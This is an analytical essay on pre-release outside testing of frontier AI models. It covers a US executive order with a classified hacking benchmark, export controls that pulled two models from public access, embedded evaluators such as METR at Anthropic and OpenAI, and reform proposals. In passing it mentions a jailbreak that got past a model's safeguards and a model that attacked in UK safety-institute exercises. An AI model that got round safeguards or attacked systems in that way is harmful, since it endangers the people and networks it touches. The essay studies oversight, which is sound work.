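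The people who approve a release are also responsible for the company's revenue, and more access does not change that. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Anthropic has voluntarily gone further, for example by letting outside assessors work inside the company, but it could end such arrangements.

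Developers could improve this process with little effort and still make the release decision themselves. Before testing starts, a developer could write down which results would stop or restrict the release, how many trials it will run, and under what conditions. It could publish this plan with the system card, so readers could see whether a bad result led to a restriction or to a new argument for why the result didn't matter. Anthropic is right that fixed tests go out of date, so the plan could change with each model.

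## Outside testing of frontier models before release

Governments and nonprofit groups test some frontier models before release, which can correct for a developer's optimism about its own product. No US federal law requires developers to submit models for this testing. The US government finished a voluntary framework for these tests in August 2026, and that autumn Anthropic and OpenAI let outside assessors work inside their companies.

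### What the American framework tests

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the government tests models only for "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA are responsible for the benchmark tests, and the NSA's director then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

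Under the order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, which may be earlier than public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes them as coming before public release. A power company on the partner list could use the model to look for holes in its own network before criminals have it. The framework is therefore closer to a head start for defenders than a gate, because a worrying result mainly affects who gets the model first.

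The order makes the benchmark classified. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the thresholds are also classified and that the framework is unclassified but unpublished. Only participating companies will get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Keeping the tests secret makes sense because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and criminals might learn from the exercises. The case for keeping the criteria for choosing partners secret seems much weaker. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Forlini, objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, adds that outsiders won't learn the reasoning behind any result, so they can't judge whether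 it was right.

The public may also learn less from older tests. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order.

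### Can a bad result stop a release?

Under the order, no test result can stop a release. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit, and Just Security, a law and policy forum, argues that the government could not have created one without a statute.

But the government can also use export controls, which the Commerce Department applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June, ten days after the order. Brennan Center (2026) describes a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, and according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the controls removed both models from public access. Officials worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards)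 apparently prompted the decision, which rested on no formal test or agreed threshold.

Two weeks later OpenAI was planning an open launch of GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it started with a small group of partners on 26 June and launched broadly on 9 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The GPT-5.6 delay is better evidence for this than the action against Anthropic, because OpenAI held back without a formal order, having just seen what happened to a competitor. In neither case, though, had the government said beforehand what a model had to do to be released, so the developers couldn't prepare to meet its conditions.

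### Unpublished, and perhaps unused

On 3 August, a White House official said the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline but did not say when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026). By then, a coalition from the left and right had called for its publication. Federal agencies also faced a lawsuit (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

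It is unclear whether anyone has used the finished version, and the government does not appear to have named any model that went through it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Google, for example, had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. Testing may well have continued as before.

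### Should a bank trust the test?

PYMNTS's *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026) suggests that banks and other regulated companies could soon treat the voluntary test as something like "a seal of inspection". TechTarget (2026) similarly suggests that taking part may become an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. These predictions are plausible. SOC 2 reports, for example, became a condition of many software sales because buyers kept asking for them.

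A bank would first have to work out whether a pass means scoring above or below the NSA's threshold, because a salesperson could promote either result. A model below the threshold has shown limited hacking ability, perhaps because it isn't very capable at anything, while a model above it is among the strongest available and more dangerous if misused.

The name of the test could also mislead. PYMNTS calls it a cybersecurity assessment, which a buyer might take to mean that someone checked how secure the model is. But the tests gauge offensive capabilities, as Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, explains. Here is what a bank or hospital could learn from the result:

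| What the buyer wants to know | What the cyber test shows | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Could criminals use this model to attack us? | Something, if the buyer learns the result | The same test with the public version's safeguards on |
| Could an instruction hidden in a document make it leak our data? | Almost nothing, because attacking and resisting attack are different skills | Simulated attacks on the buyer's own installation |
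| Does it reject loan applicants who would repay? | Nothing | Past loans with known outcomes, compared across groups |
| Does it rank a patient with a heart attack too low? | Nothing | The hospital's own past cases |

Even the better evidence on lending is incomplete, since a bank doesn't know which of the people it turned down would have repaid.

Models that lend fairly and models that don't are presumably about equally likely to get a given result on a hacking test. So if 60% of the models on sale lend fairly, about 60% of those with the government's seal do too, and the bank learns nothing about a model's lending from the seal.

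Relying on the seal instead of a relevant test could cause harm. Suppose a model with the seal wrongly rejects 12% of applicants who would repay, while a rival without it wrongly rejects 6%. Among 10,000 such applicants, a bank that chose the model with the seal would turn away 600 more. The rival might lack the seal only because its developer never saw the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) worry that Washington is deciding who gets a head start.

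The test is more relevant if the bank plans to give an AI agent access to its network, because an agent skilled at hacking could do more damage there. But the bank would learn little from the test about how likely the agent is to misbehave. Mythos 5.1, for example, attacked far less often than Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, and the difference was mostly not due to a lack of skill.

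### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The embedded assessors look at much more than hacking. Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started to receive "employee-like access".

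OpenAI followed in mid-November and made agreements with four groups: METR; Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive people; Transluce, which builds tools for examining models' behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. OpenAI describes the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
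|---|---|---|
| Scope | Safety practices and commitments, incidents, and the alignment of models and their training | Agreed with each group |
| Access | Six people with company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Embedded, within the agreed scope |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI, for confidential information |
| Who may delay publication | Anthropic has no veto, though a dispute over redactions could take time | OpenAI can request a delay |
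| Who decides on release | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leaders |

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes METR's access and the redactions, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that there is no veto. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

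Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR also discloses ties that might require an accountant to step aside. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them.

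The objection about authority is correct. The one about independence is weaker, because METR has since contradicted Anthropic on a sensitive point. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. This matters because doubling the pace of AI progress can put a model over the company's automated-research threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which METR read. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two.

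METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, since nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold unless someone with the private figures told them.

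Brinsa complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence. Some redaction is unavoidable, because the evidence can include commercial secrets or information useful to attackers. METR dealt with this fairly well in a pilot from February to March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Developers could promise never to remove such a statement, so that readers would know whether the assessor thought the missing material mattered, even though they couldn't see it.

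### Proposals for stronger testing

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the executive order but changing who checks the tests. The NSA helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. The proposal would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

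This would be a real improvement, but the centres would be more independent of OpenAI than of the NSA. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which already has contracts with the centres and would choose the assessors.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. Without them, according to the Center for American Progress, the administration could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened. Publishing criteria would take little effort and make such favoritism harder, and the criteria needn't reveal anything about the classified tests.

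Britain's approach is to increase the supply of assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) covers AI products in general, not only frontier models. It counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or less than £2 million each on average. Independent third-party firms are a fairly small part of that market. The roadmap suggests the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption come down, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

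A bigger market would mean more trained testers, but they wouldn't necessarily be strict. The Gujarat experiment suggests that strictness depends heavily on who chooses and pays them. The government that published the roadmap left office in 2026, so whether its plans go ahead depends on its successor.

Congress could make testing compulsory. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356), that would require evaluation of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that covers security testing of frontier models. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional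 override.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any compulsory checkpoint will "inevitably become a tool of political power". It prefers that developers voluntarily share models with CAISI a few weeks before release. That argument was reasonable in May, but in June the administration pulled two models from the market without any such checkpoint, so leaving testing voluntary doesn't prevent political interference. A law with published criteria and a right to go to court would at least give developers a way to challenge a decision.

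### Money, testers and time

The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that its proposal would add time and expense, but considers this manageable because the research centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The executive order provided no new funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear what resources the benchmark will need and which organisations should do the technical work. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers.

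Skilled testers may be harder to find than money. METR is on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists, probably because few groups can do this work. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators, so she has a stake in the subject, but she is right. Evaluators with full access could still miss a dangerous ability if they didn't know how to elicit it.

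Developers object most to delay. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review, which the final version cut to 30 after industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow releases. Their concern was reasonable, since a 90-day review would have required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 by 3 June, around the time it launched Mythos 5.

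Thirty days is probably enough to run a benchmark but may not be enough to explain a strange result. The UK AI Security Institute took 87 days to publish its investigation of Mythos 5's attack, and even then could not fully explain it. Under the current order, the developer could refuse a request for more time. A more flexible rule would keep the 30 days for ordinary cases and let testers ask for longer when they find something they can't explain.
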